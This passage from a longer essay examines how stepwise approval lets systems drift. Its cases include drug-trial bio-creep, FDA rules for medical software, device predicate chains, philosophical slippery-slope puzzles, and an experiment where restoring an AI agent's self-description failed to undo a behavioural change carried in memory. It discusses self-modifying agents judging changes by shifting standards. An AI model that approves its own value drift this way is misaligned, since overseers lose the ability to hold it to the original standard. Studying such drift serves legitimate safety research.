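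Measuring changes in a model's parameters is an unreliable way to measure changes in its behaviour. Suppose the loan program approves every applicant with a score of at least 600, and 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants on file score exactly 600. Raising the cut-off to 601 changes one parameter by less than 0.2% but reverses 20% of the decisions.

A large change in the parameters may also have no effect. Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a language model's weights in a way that left its outputs exactly the same. A tolerance of $K$ nats allows a parameter with Fisher information $F$ to change by about $\sqrt{2K/F}$. With $K = 0.001$, this is 0.045 if $F$ is 1 and 4.5 if $F$ is 0.0001. If $F$ is zero for every value of the parameter, the tolerance does not limit how far the parameter can change.

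Experiments on forgetting also favour measures of behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on a new task and measured how much earlier ability they lost. How much the weights changed did not reliably predict forgetting, but KL from the original model, measured on the new task, did. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a small image classifier and 71% for language models. Reinforcement learning reached the same performance as training on example answers with a smaller KL, even without a KL penalty, which helps to explain why it caused less forgetting.

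*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that models' safety and helpfulness scores fell as later training increased their KL divergence from the model before that training. The decline was smaller for larger models, so the same KL did not always mean the same decline. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which leaves almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

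## Approving each version against the last: drug trials and medical software

Even with a suitable measure of change, how far an agent can drift depends on which earlier version the reviewers compare with each new one. Drug researchers have worried about this choice since at least 2003, because manufacturers often test a new drug against another recent drug instead of a placebo.

In many of these tests, called non-inferiority trials, researchers check only that the new drug is not much worse than the old one. A slightly less effective drug may still benefit patients if it is safer, cheaper or easier to take. Once a good treatment exists, it can also be unethical to give some patients a placebo. As Mo, Lim and colleagues explain in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020), researchers first set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of efficacy they would accept. After the trial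 they calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference between the drugs. The new drug passes if even the largest loss in that range is smaller than the margin.

### How losses add up along a chain of drugs

Suppose an established drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points. A new drug that cures only 70% has a 2.5% chance of passing. Smaller losses pass much more easily. If the trial is large enough to pass an equally good drug 90% of the time, it will pass a drug that cures 77.5% of patients 68% of the time. Doctors may then adopt that drug, and the next manufacturer may use it as the comparator. If three more drugs in turn each lose another 2.5 points, the last one cures 70%. The chance that all four pass is

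$$0.681^4 \approx 0.22,$$

almost nine times the chance of a drug that loses the same 10 points in a single trial against the original.

Researchers call this bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi and colleagues, 2026) warns of it in migraine prevention, where several similar drugs now compete. If drug B passes a trial against A and drug C passes one against B, but nobody compares C with A, the permitted losses can add up unnoticed, in proportion to the number of trials.

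*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern for coronary stents and heart valves, which manufacturers may test only against the previous generation. Many of those trials had relative margins above 1.5. If a margin lets the rate of bad outcomes rise by half, two such steps could multiply it by 2.25. Creep can also occur when researchers shorten a course of treatment a little in each trial, using the last accepted duration as the comparator. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this by testing all the durations in one trial.

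Worse drugs are more likely to pass if patients don't take their assigned treatment, because the usual analysis compares the groups as assigned, whatever the patients took. Suppose 30% of each group switches to the other group's drug. Then only 70% of the group assigned the new drug takes it, 30% of the other group takes it too, and a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 4. Mo and colleagues describe a simulated chain of treatments A, B, C and D, which were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard of care. When all patients took their assigned treatment, A had a 2% chance of acceptance. When 30% of each group switched, even D had a 7% chance of becoming the standard of care.

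An even greater danger is that the comparator may not work in a particular trial, because a useless drug would then look as effective as it. *Through the looking glass* points out that a non-inferiority trial has no internal check for this. The whole benefit of treatment could be lost in a single trial, however small the margin.

### What registered trials show

Examples and simulations like these show only that bio-creep is possible. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, looked for signs that it was happening. They searched a US government register for non-inferiority trials from January 2000 to December 2007 and found 113, of which 83 met their criteria. Of the 74 that had finished, they obtained final results for 63. To their surprise, the average effect favoured the new treatments. They concluded that a decline was not imminent, at least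 on average.

Gladstone and Vach's later paper, *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014), cites other analyses that put the average difference between new treatments and their comparators close to zero, including one of 170 published trials from 1991 to 2008. If the average is close to zero, gains partly offset losses. Treatments that fail their trials also drop out, which should raise the average among those that doctors adopt. But an average over all of medicine could hide a decline in one field, and it can't replace following individual chains of drugs from one generation to the next.

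Gladstone and Vach also asked how well the margins would protect patients if most new treatments were worse than the old ones. They collected the margins of 174 trials. In trials that counted successes and failures, such as whether a patient was cured, the median margin was 10 percentage points, and researchers expected the old treatment to succeed about 82% of the time on average. They then simulated each trial 10,000 times, assuming that 69% of new treatments are truly worse. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse than the old treatment. When they assumed 50%, which they think may be more realistic, the average was 36%. Both figures measure how weak the protection would be under these assumptions, not how many approved drugs are worse.

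In their guidance, regulators typically aim for margins that preserve at least half of the comparator's benefit over placebo. If each trial in a chain applied this standard to the latest drug, the guaranteed share of the original benefit would fall to a quarter after two trials and an eighth after three. Lev and colleagues recommend basing margins at least partly on the comparator's own trials against placebo, instead of on an earlier comparison between two drugs. The placebo then serves as a fixed reference, so a comparator that has already lost much of its benefit no longer looks like a good choice.

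### Simulated approval rules for diagnostic software

Manufacturers can update software far more often than they can develop drugs, so a chain of approvals can grow much faster. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a system for regulating medical software that uses machine learning. A manufacturer would describe which changes it planned and how it would test them. Once the FDA approved the plan, the manufacturer could release those changes without an FDA review of each one.

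Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several rules for approving such updates. The software in their simulations decides whether a patient has a disease. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable relative to an earlier version if it is no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one. The rules differ in which earlier version this test refers to:

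- The last-version rule compares each update with the most recently approved version.
- The original-version rule compares it with the first version.
- The all-versions rule compares it with every version approved so far.

In the first simulation, the manufacturer's proposals slowly got worse. Each one lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. This could happen without bad intentions, for instance if a manufacturer makes the software cheaper by using fewer measurements.

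The first update might lower sensitivity by 0.025 and raise specificity by 0.0125. This is acceptable relative to the original, because the loss is within the margin and specificity improved. The second update raises sensitivity by 0.0125 and lowers specificity by 0.025, which is acceptable relative to the first. But both measures are now 0.0125 below the original. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because neither measure improved, even though both losses are well within the margin. Every further pair of updates lowers both measures by another 0.0125.

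Feng and colleagues ran this simulation 50 times, with 200 time points in each run. The original version scored about 0.79 on both measures. Under the last-version rule, the software in use at the end scored about 0.72 on both. Under the original-version and all-versions rules, it scored about 0.78.

Only about nine updates per run passed under the last-version rule, because the manufacturer had to show each small improvement statistically with patient data. More data would probably not have prevented the decline. Each update really was acceptable relative to the version before it, so a more accurate test would have approved more of them. Feng and colleagues left the approve-everything rule out of this comparison because it always ended with software no better than guessing.

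The simulation was designed to produce bio-creep, so it can't be used to estimate how often real manufacturers would propose such updates. It does show that software can get worse on both measures under a rule that requires every update to be better on one.

### When the original is too low a bar

The order of the rules reversed when the software had room to improve. In the second simulation, which had 100 time points, the original scored only 0.70 on both measures. The proposals got better for the first 15 time points, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten time points. The table gives the average results of both simulations. Specificity was almost the same as sensitivity in each case.

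| Compare each update with | Declining proposals: updates approved | Final sensitivity | Alternating proposals: updates approved | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 |
| The last approved version | 8.9 | 0.715 | 2.7 | 0.801 |
| The original | 1.2 | 0.779 | 42.4 | 0.749 |
| All approved versions | 1.0 | 0.778 | 1.9 | 0.799 |

Once the software had reached 0.80, a version that scored 0.75 was a clear step back, but it still passed under the original-version rule because it was well above the original. The rule let through both good and bad updates, so the software's quality rose and fell with the proposals. The final 0.749 therefore partly reflects when the simulation stopped. Averages over the whole run give a fairer comparison. They were 0.766 under the original-version rule, 0.791 under the last-version rule and 0.762 if the manufacturer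 released everything.

The original-version rule still worked as intended in this simulation, since the software stayed better than the original. But after the software had improved by 0.10, staying better than the original was a weak requirement. Similarly, if the lender compared each later loan program's accuracy only with the first program's 70%, a fall from 95% to 75% would be allowed.

The last-version rule did well here because sensitivity and specificity seem to have moved together. A declining version was worse than the last one on both measures, so it failed. In the first simulation, every update improved one measure and worsened the other, so the manufacturer could always cite an improvement. The safety of the last-version rule therefore depends on which updates the manufacturer proposes.

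### Comparing each update with every earlier version

The all-versions rule did well in both simulations. If $m_0, \dots, m_N$ are the scores of the approved versions on one measure, a new version must satisfy

$$m_{\text{new}} \ge \max(m_0, \dots, m_N) - 0.05.$$

Leaving aside measurement error, neither measure can therefore fall more than 0.05 below the best score any approved version has reached. This floor rises when the software improves, and it never falls. Each new version must also beat every earlier version on at least one measure, so it can't be worse than the original on both.

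Measurement error makes this harder to guarantee. Every test carries some risk of passing a bad update, and the risk adds up over many updates. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the update is unacceptable relative to any previously approved version. Their procedure limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Because the chance of at least one bad approval can't exceed the expected number, that chance is at most 20% per window.

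The limit is divided among the updates proposed in a window. Each update has a maximum permitted probability of being wrongly approved, and these maximums may add up to at most 0.2. If 15 updates share the limit equally, each gets about 0.013. The last-version and original-version rules allow 0.05 for every update, however many there are. A typical test needs about 50% more data at 0.013 than at 0.05 to have the same chance of approving a good update.

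Comparing an update with many earlier versions doesn't use more of the budget. The procedure starts with the oldest version and stops as soon as the update fails a comparison. A bad update can get through only if it passes every comparison, including the first one it should fail. The probability of passing that one by mistake is no higher than the update's share of the budget.

However, when a test leaves the 15-point window, its share of the error budget becomes available again. The procedure therefore allows up to about 2.7 bad approvals on average over 200 time points, and twice as many over 400. The limit on errors is thus a tolerance per period, so the total it allows grows in proportion to time. An infinitely long window would keep the expected total at 0.2, but the budget would gradually run out, and even good updates would then have little chance of approval. Feng and colleagues suggest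 that experts could instead do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

Stricter testing also delays good updates. Feng and colleagues measured this effect in two further simulations. In one, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing set of patient data. In the other, each proposal was 4% better than the version in use. The table gives the average sensitivity over the whole run.

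| Compare each update with | Retraining on more data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (approve everything) | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| The last approved version | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| The original | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| All approved versions | 0.825 | 0.753 |

All the rules led to nearly the same final quality, about 0.95 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, but patients waited longer for it under some rules than under others. In both cases, average sensitivity was less than 0.02 lower under the all-versions rule than under the last-version rule. When the manufacturer was only retraining on more data, any testing lowered average sensitivity by much more than that, because patients kept an inferior version while evidence for the better one accumulated.

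Feng and colleagues also developed a variant that adds to the budget whenever the manufacturer proves a version is better than the previous benchmark. It was slightly faster when proposals improved quickly, averaging 0.757 in the last column. In the first two simulations, it ended within 0.002 of the all-versions rule.

These guarantees assume that the patients and the disease stay much the same. In a final simulation, the performance of different versions rose and fell at different times, so a version that was worse on average could look better for a while. Under the all-versions rule, average sensitivity was 0.687, compared with 0.712 if the manufacturer had never changed the software. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposed a procedure for such conditions that uses monitoring data to learn how readily to approve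 updates. The software may also decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. If conditions don't change too abruptly, its average loss can't exceed that amount plus a margin. This limit isn't set relative to any earlier version, so it holds however many updates there are.

### Chains of device clearances

Chains of approvals have existed for decades among medical devices in the United States. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can market a device by demonstrating that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. According to *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, this means that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market through a 510(k), as may its own predicate.

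*Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) describes how two such steps led from a drug test to a cancer test. In 1995 the FDA cleared a kit for detecting illegal drugs. In 2005 the kit served as the predicate for software that helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders, and in 2008 that software became the predicate for a test that identifies where in the body a tumour came from. The three products had in common a computer program that compares samples with a database.

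Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced longer chains. Surgeons implant these meshes to support weak tissue. The FDA cleared 77 of them from 2013 to 2015, and 74 had public information about their predicates. These 74 had a median of 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. They traced 52 of the 74 back to just six meshes from before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove that devices were safe and effective. The other chains broke off because records were missing.

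The immediate predicates were much newer, on average only 4.5 years older than the meshes that cited them. Manufacturers were using a moving reference, one that changed along with the devices. The FDA does not report the full ancestry of a device, so a flaw can pass down the chain unnoticed. Twelve of the 74 meshes descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. The recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years, long enough to become predicates for others.

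A mesh descended from a recalled one doesn't necessarily have the same flaw. Zargar and Carr counted claims of equivalence, not changes in safety from one generation to the next. For the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, they found no public clinical data from which to measure those changes.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, found large changes in function along such a chain. They traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si surgical robot through 50 devices in 15 FDA product categories, including freezing instruments, ultrasonic cutters and a surgical sponge. Much of the change came from combining features of several predicates in one device, which can change a product more in one step than gradual modification does. They did not show that the change was harmful, and they point out that banning all such change would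 also prevent useful innovation.

Most medical devices with machine learning now reach the US market this way. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) counted 168 authorizations in 2024, 159 of them through the 510(k) procedure. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, about half the average for the meshes. A chain of these devices can therefore take roughly twice as many steps in the same time. Nearly two thirds of the predicates also used machine learning.

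The FDA treats updates to a single device more strictly than chains of different devices. According to its *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a manufacturer needs a new clearance if a change "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, it only has to keep records and follow its own quality procedures. Arnall Golden Gregory's *When Is a Software Change Really a Change That Requires FDA Review* (2016) reports that the FDA's draft of this guidance recommended comparing the device with the most recently cleared version and considering the cumulative effect of changes. Small changes therefore count together until the next clearance, when the newly cleared version becomes the reference. If a manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, it could avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones.

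*§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 2022, lets manufacturers change a device without a new clearance if they follow a plan that the FDA has approved in advance, much as in the 2019 proposal. Only the version from before those changes may serve as a predicate for other devices, so a competitor can't base a clearance on an updated version that the FDA has never reviewed. The chain of predicates can still drift whenever the FDA clears a new device. In 2024, only 28 of the 168 devices with machine learning had such a plan.

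## When each version of an agent approves the next

FDA reviewers are separate from the devices they clear, so changing a device doesn't change the reviewers' standards. A person has no such outside reviewer, so earlier changes of mind shape how they judge the next one. The same is true of software that evaluates its own updates.

Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, uses Gandhi to illustrate the problem. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could save lives with the money. Then he gets the same offer again. He might want to stop after five pills, because at 95% of his old reluctance he can still be sure of living by his ideals. But 95%-Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism than the original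 did.

Suppose every version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing up to 5 more points of reluctance, but no more.

| Reluctance of the Gandhi who decides | Lowest reluctance he accepts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 99% | 94% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 5% | 0% |

The original Gandhi accepts a total drift of 5 points. A version that has already drifted by $D$ points accepts $D + 5$. Each pill raises this limit by as much as it changes Gandhi, so the limit stays 5 points ahead of him. After the first pill, his limit already allows a sixth. After 100 pills he has $100 million and no reluctance left, although each pill changed him by only a fifth of what he would have accepted at the time.

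A fixed reference limits drift only if whoever uses it still applies the original standard. The coffee drinker who went through 400 cups without objecting had the same palate throughout, so he needed only to compare the last cup with the first to notice the difference. Comparing himself with the original would not help 95%-Gandhi in the same way. He can see exactly how far he has moved, but he judges the distance by his present values, which make the original seem rather too strict.

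### Committing to a stopping point

Alexander's remedy is to set a fence at a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Before taking any pills, Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

The oath works only as long as 95%-Gandhi still cares about keeping oaths, and Alexander expects him to be eager to swear a new one at 90%. The friend takes no pills, so the friend's resolve doesn't weaken with Gandhi's. But the friend can destroy the possessions only once, and a Gandhi at 95% who means to take five more pills expects to earn $5 million. To deter him, the possessions must be worth more than $5 million to him at that point, whatever they were worth to the original Gandhi.

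An arbitrary limit can be easier to keep if it is conspicuous. Alexander describes playing a computer game late in the evening and wanting to stop at midnight. At midnight, playing for ten more minutes always looks better than stopping, and at 12:10 it does again. The player can resist by treating the choice as stopping at midnight or probably playing all night. This is believable because no later time stands out as midnight does, so a player who continues past midnight has no credible stopping point left.

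Another reply is that a foresighted Gandhi needs no fence. He can predict that each version of himself will accept the next pill, so he should treat taking the first as choosing the whole series of pills, and refuse it. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman call a general form of this argument the imputation objection. If a first decision probably leads to a bad end, that end counts against the decision, and a well-informed person shouldn't be tempted by it.

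| The original Gandhi | Pills taken | Money | Reluctance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers one pill at a time | 100 | $100 million | 0% |
| Foresees the slope but has no fence | 0 | $0 | 100% |
| Foresees the slope and has a reliable fence | 5 | $5 million | 95% |

If Gandhi foresees where the pills lead and refuses them all, he stays a pacifist but misses the five pills he would have been glad to take. Alexander finds it odd to refuse even the first, since 99%-Gandhi might act almost exactly like the original. Foresight is therefore a good reason to build a fence before starting, and to refuse the first pill if no reliable fence is available. Foresight also requires the original Gandhi to know how later versions will choose, which is easy in a story with a fixed 5-point rule and much harder for a real agent.

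Rizzo and Whitman also consider the objection that people can refuse a bad step when they come to it. 95%-Gandhi could refuse the sixth pill, but he takes it because by then he doesn't think it is a bad step.

### The self-torturer

This kind of slide can happen even when values don't change. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man whose preferences stay the same throughout. He wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. At 1,000, he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly return the money to be back at 0.

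At every setting he prefers the next one, because it feels the same and pays $10,000 more. Yet he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his preferences run in a circle. *Dynamic Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats such cases as part of a general problem in which every choice in a series can seem perfectly suited to a person's concerns while the series as a whole serves them badly.

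In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the man may try out other settings at the start of each week before the dial returns to its place, so he can always compare his present state with a fixed reference, the 0 setting, and see how much comfort he has lost. To decide when to stop, he also needs a rule about how much total loss to accept, because each week he still chooses between two settings that feel alike.

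Quinn thought that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson agrees, using a version that pays £10,000 a turn. Elson would accept an occasional ache in the arm for £50,000, and admits that £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. People also settle on eight hours of sleep or a limit of 2°C of global warming without a reason for that exact number. Elson advises sticking to the chosen number anyway.

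It is harder to say why the man should stick to his plan. Suppose he planned to stop at 300. When he gets there, 301 looks better than 300, for the same reason that each earlier setting looked better than the one before it. Quinn held that a reasonable plan still binds a person who, when making it, correctly anticipated all the facts, including their own later preferences. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that it is irrational to abandon a plan if one can foresee regretting doing so.

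White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that these answers don't cover a man who never made a plan. Suppose he assumes that he will stop before the pain gets bad, and ends up at 1,000. He has broken no plan, but he has surely gone wrong. Failing to plan wasn't his main mistake, because another man might also fail to plan but happen to stop in time, and he would have avoided the main mistake.

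Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose proposal White discusses, locate the mistake in the whole pattern of choices. A tolerably pain-free life is a vague goal, like writing a good book. Writing one takes many days, but no particular day is essential, so someone can fail to write the book without any single day off being irrational. In the same way, the man can be irrational in going to 1,000 even though no single turn of the dial was irrational.

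White's solution is to judge each choice by the plans that would have been reasonable at the outset, whether or not the man made one. If no reasonable plan would have gone beyond 400, he should stop by 400. Likewise, if the lender's managers never set a limit on total drift, they can't defend a large drift by pointing out that it broke no rule. They should have stopped earlier if every limit they could reasonably have set at the start would have ruled it out.

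White notes that defenders of standard rational choice theory have to reject the puzzle's premise that, for any two neighbouring settings, a person offered only that one choice could rationally take the higher setting and the money. If they are right, some turn of the dial is a mistake even on its own. The man would still need to find out which one, and he can't tell from the sensation in his body.

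### Steps that other people approve

In a legislature or a company, the people who approve a step may not be those who approved the earlier steps. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh asks how one decision can make other people more likely to take a further step later. Volokh leaves aside cases where the original decision-makers come to favour the further step themselves, so applying the answers to a single agent goes beyond the original argument.

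Sometimes people let a series of small changes through without altering their views. Volokh's example is a proposed ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, and nobody expects the ban to have much effect on crime or gun rights, so most voters don't think it worth their time. They may defer to institutions they generally trust. Those who object risk looking extreme or petty, and a politician may concede a small issue to gain something on a larger one. Reporters also prefer a new story to the sixth or seventh step in an old one, so public scrutiny can decline as the total change grows.

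Small steps get through most easily when their supporters are committed and their opponents are not. But Volokh points out that if some people fight every tax increase, however small, a government may find it easier to raise the rate from 20% to 40% all at once than in ten steps of 2 points each.

A step can also change what people think of the next one. Most people have no time to work out for themselves whether, say, a drug is dangerous, so they reasonably treat its being illegal as some evidence that it is. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. In a survey Volokh cites, support for racial preferences in federal contracting was 43%, but 57% among people the interviewer had told that Congress had already enacted them. Volokh conjectures that the effect is strongest where people have no firm views, trust the legal system and find the question complicated.

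Judges can reason in a similar way. In 1999 the Vermont Supreme Court held that the state must give same-sex couples the benefits of marriage. It relied partly on laws the legislature had already passed letting such couples adopt children and banning discrimination based on sexual orientation. A lender's staff might likewise take the postcode weight in the current program as evidence that someone checked it and found it sound, and so worry less about raising it.

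### When drift loosens the standard

If approvers become more tolerant as the agent drifts, total drift can grow much faster than $N\varepsilon$. Suppose that at drift $D$ they allow a step of up to

$$\varepsilon(1 + gD),$$

where $g$ measures how quickly the standard loosens. With $g = 1$, a drift of 1 doubles the tolerance. With $g = 0$, the tolerance is constant, as it was for Gandhi, whose acceptable range moved but never widened.

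If every step is as large as possible and points the same way, then

$$D_{n+1} = D_n + \varepsilon(1 + gD_n).$$

Multiplying by $g$ and adding 1 gives

$$1 + gD_{n+1} = (1 + g\varepsilon)(1 + gD_n).$$

The quantity $1 + gD$ starts at 1 and grows by the same factor at every step, so after $N$ steps

$$D_N = \frac{(1 + g\varepsilon)^N - 1}{g}.$$

The table shows total drift for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

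| Steps | Constant tolerance | $g = 1$ | $g = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 26 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 3,458 |

With $g = 5$, the hundredth step alone can be 1.25, more than a constant tolerance permits over all hundred steps combined. The first ten steps look much the same in all three columns, so it would be hard to tell from an early record of drift that the standard was loosening. To estimate $g$, one would have to ask versions at several distances from the original how large a further change they would accept.

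A generous bound on total drift also takes much less time to reach when the standard loosens. A drift of 10 takes 1,000 steps under a constant tolerance but only 81 with $g = 5$. Halving $\varepsilon$ still roughly doubles the time to reach any given drift.

If people instead grow more wary as the changes mount up, $g$ is negative, and the tolerance shrinks toward zero as drift approaches $1/|g|$. With $g = -1$, total drift is 0.63 after 100 steps and never exceeds 1. The stepwise rule then limits total drift, even though nobody wrote a limit into it. The formula is only a model, and real standards need not change in proportion to drift. It is mainly useful for showing how much total drift depends on whether each change makes the next one easier or harder to accept.

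### Whether approval at every step is enough

Even if every version of an agent freely approved the next one and knew what it was agreeing to, the first version might not approve of the last. Philosophers of personal identity found the same problem when thinking about memory.

John Locke held that a person today is the same as a person in the past if today's person can remember that past from the inside. In 1785 Thomas Reid answered with the story of a brave officer who had been flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captured an enemy standard and still remembered the flogging. As an old general, he remembered capturing the standard but had completely forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy. But by the same test he isn't,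 because he has no memory of being the boy.

A person can remember the previous stage of life at every stage and still, by the last, have forgotten the first. This happens for the same reason that, in the sorites paradox, each step can be close to the next while the first and last are far apart. Likewise, if each version of an agent approves of the next, the first may still not approve of the last. The boy might have admired the officer, and the officer might have been content to become the general, even though the general would have appalled the boy.

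Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes the two relations that Reid's story brings into conflict. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an experience, an intention later carried out, or a belief or desire that persists. Connectedness comes in degrees, and it is strong if there are at least half as many direct links as normally hold from one day to the next. Psychological continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections. The general is continuous with the boy through the officer, even if few direct links remain between the general and the boy.

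Direct connectedness can fall quite quickly while continuity holds. Suppose 99% of an agent's direct links survive each step, and lost links never return. Neighbouring versions are always strongly connected, so continuity is preserved. But after 100 steps only about 37% of the original links remain, as with an agent whose owner replaces parts at random. A stepwise comparison checks each step in Parfit's chain, while a limit on total drift checks something closer to direct connectedness.

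Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than the chain, and should affect how much people care about their distant future. Other philosophers give more weight to the chain, and they have a good case. Few seven-year-olds would approve of the adults they become, but it would be absurd to let them forbid the change, because the adult knows things the child could not have known. Rizzo and Whitman describe a related complaint about slippery-slope arguments, the presentism objection: if the last step looks right to the person who takes it, why should an earlier point of view count for more?

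One answer is that approval from a changed agent may be very weak evidence. Gandhi's later versions accept another 5 points whatever their current level. They would do so whether the earlier pills had made them wiser or worse, so their approval can't show which happened.

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) argues that some criterion has to stay stable whenever a system selects a change, but that a later change may target that criterion. If the old criterion approves its own replacement, the approval is valid only by the old criterion. If another criterion approves it, someone has to specify which one and how it relates to the old one. Koch calls this the evaluative lock. Saying that an agent approved all 100 of its changes is therefore incomplete. If the criterion changed along the way, the agent may have judged each change by a different standard and used the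 original one only once.

Koch adds that there are few uncontroversial examples of artificial systems that revise their own criterion. Developers usually set it for them. But developers can often copy an artificial system, which they can't do with a person. They can then try a change on the copy in an isolated environment and judge the result by the standard that applied before the change.

The case for giving the original a veto is strongest when people can foresee that their values will change and have reason to distrust the cause. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit a large estate. He expects to grow more conservative, so he signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she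 may feel bound by her promise to the young man, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it.

The story doesn't settle whether the older man has lost his ideals or learned something about estates. Volokh finds the same ambiguity in politics, where people can disagree about whether a change of view is learning or desensitization. A limited market in human organs might persuade voters to accept a broad one, either by showing them that it works or by dulling their moral sense. Volokh advises people to risk such a first step only if they have reason to doubt their present judgement and are fairly confident that whatever persuades others would also persuade them.

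This suggests asking whether the original would accept a change if it had the later version's evidence and reasons. That test keeps the original's standard while still allowing the agent to change. The developers of the lender's first program, who wanted accuracy, would accept a more accurate successor even though it decides many cases differently. The original Gandhi would refuse the sixth pill whatever anyone told him, because the pill changes his values without giving him a reason to change them.

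However, testing changes by the original's standard can block an improvement, and an outside judge might not be able to tell that it was one. Koch cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which people may choose knowing that their preferences will change in ways that are hard to predict. Someone may learn from such an experience what no description could have conveyed beforehand.

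### Restoring an AI agent's self-description

The original agent can exercise a veto only if someone can bring it back. This looks easy for an AI agent built on a language model, because developers can often replace a file and restart the agent. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether it is enough to restore the agent's self-description, a short text file given to the model that describes what kind of assistant it is.

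The original description called for careful answers that admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then answered users who asked for speed and confidence, and it could store these exchanges in a lasting memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memory. Another language model scored the agent's answers to five difficult requests, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. Scores ran from 1 to 7, with higher scores for a more decisive style.

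| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The edit raised the score by 5 points, and 3.4 of them (68%) remained after the restoration. A reviewer who looked only at the self-description would have found it identical to the original.

This experiment was very small, with five requests and one family of models. The users had asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to them than completeness, and the agent may simply have been following those requests, which were still in its memory. That is a problem for anyone who wants the original behaviour back, but it doesn't show that the agent's values had changed.

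The latest version of the paper adds a pilot experiment that avoids this explanation. The memory consisted of 50 general technical questions and answers, unrelated to the test and containing no requests for speed. Tallam used two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and collected 240 responses to ten tasks. Tallam measured how much each response differed in wording and meaning from the response under the original conditions, rather than having a model score the style. After the restoration, between 78% and 95% of the difference remained, depending on the model and the measure.

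These higher figures are weaker evidence that the earlier change persisted. The restored agent was about as far from the original as an agent with the edited description and no memory. For differences in meaning, the distances were 0.149 and 0.153 with GPT-4o mini, and 0.145 and 0.130 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding any 50 items to a model's context might change its answers by that much, even without an earlier change. The measure of wording also partly reflects length, because the edited description made the answers much shorter.

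Tallam accepts that the pilot can't show that memory carried the earlier change forward. In a larger experiment, with 2,700 responses, Tallam plans to clear some agents' memory when restoring the description, and to replace other agents' memory with irrelevant text of the same length.

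## Limiting the total: fixed references, budgets and moving references

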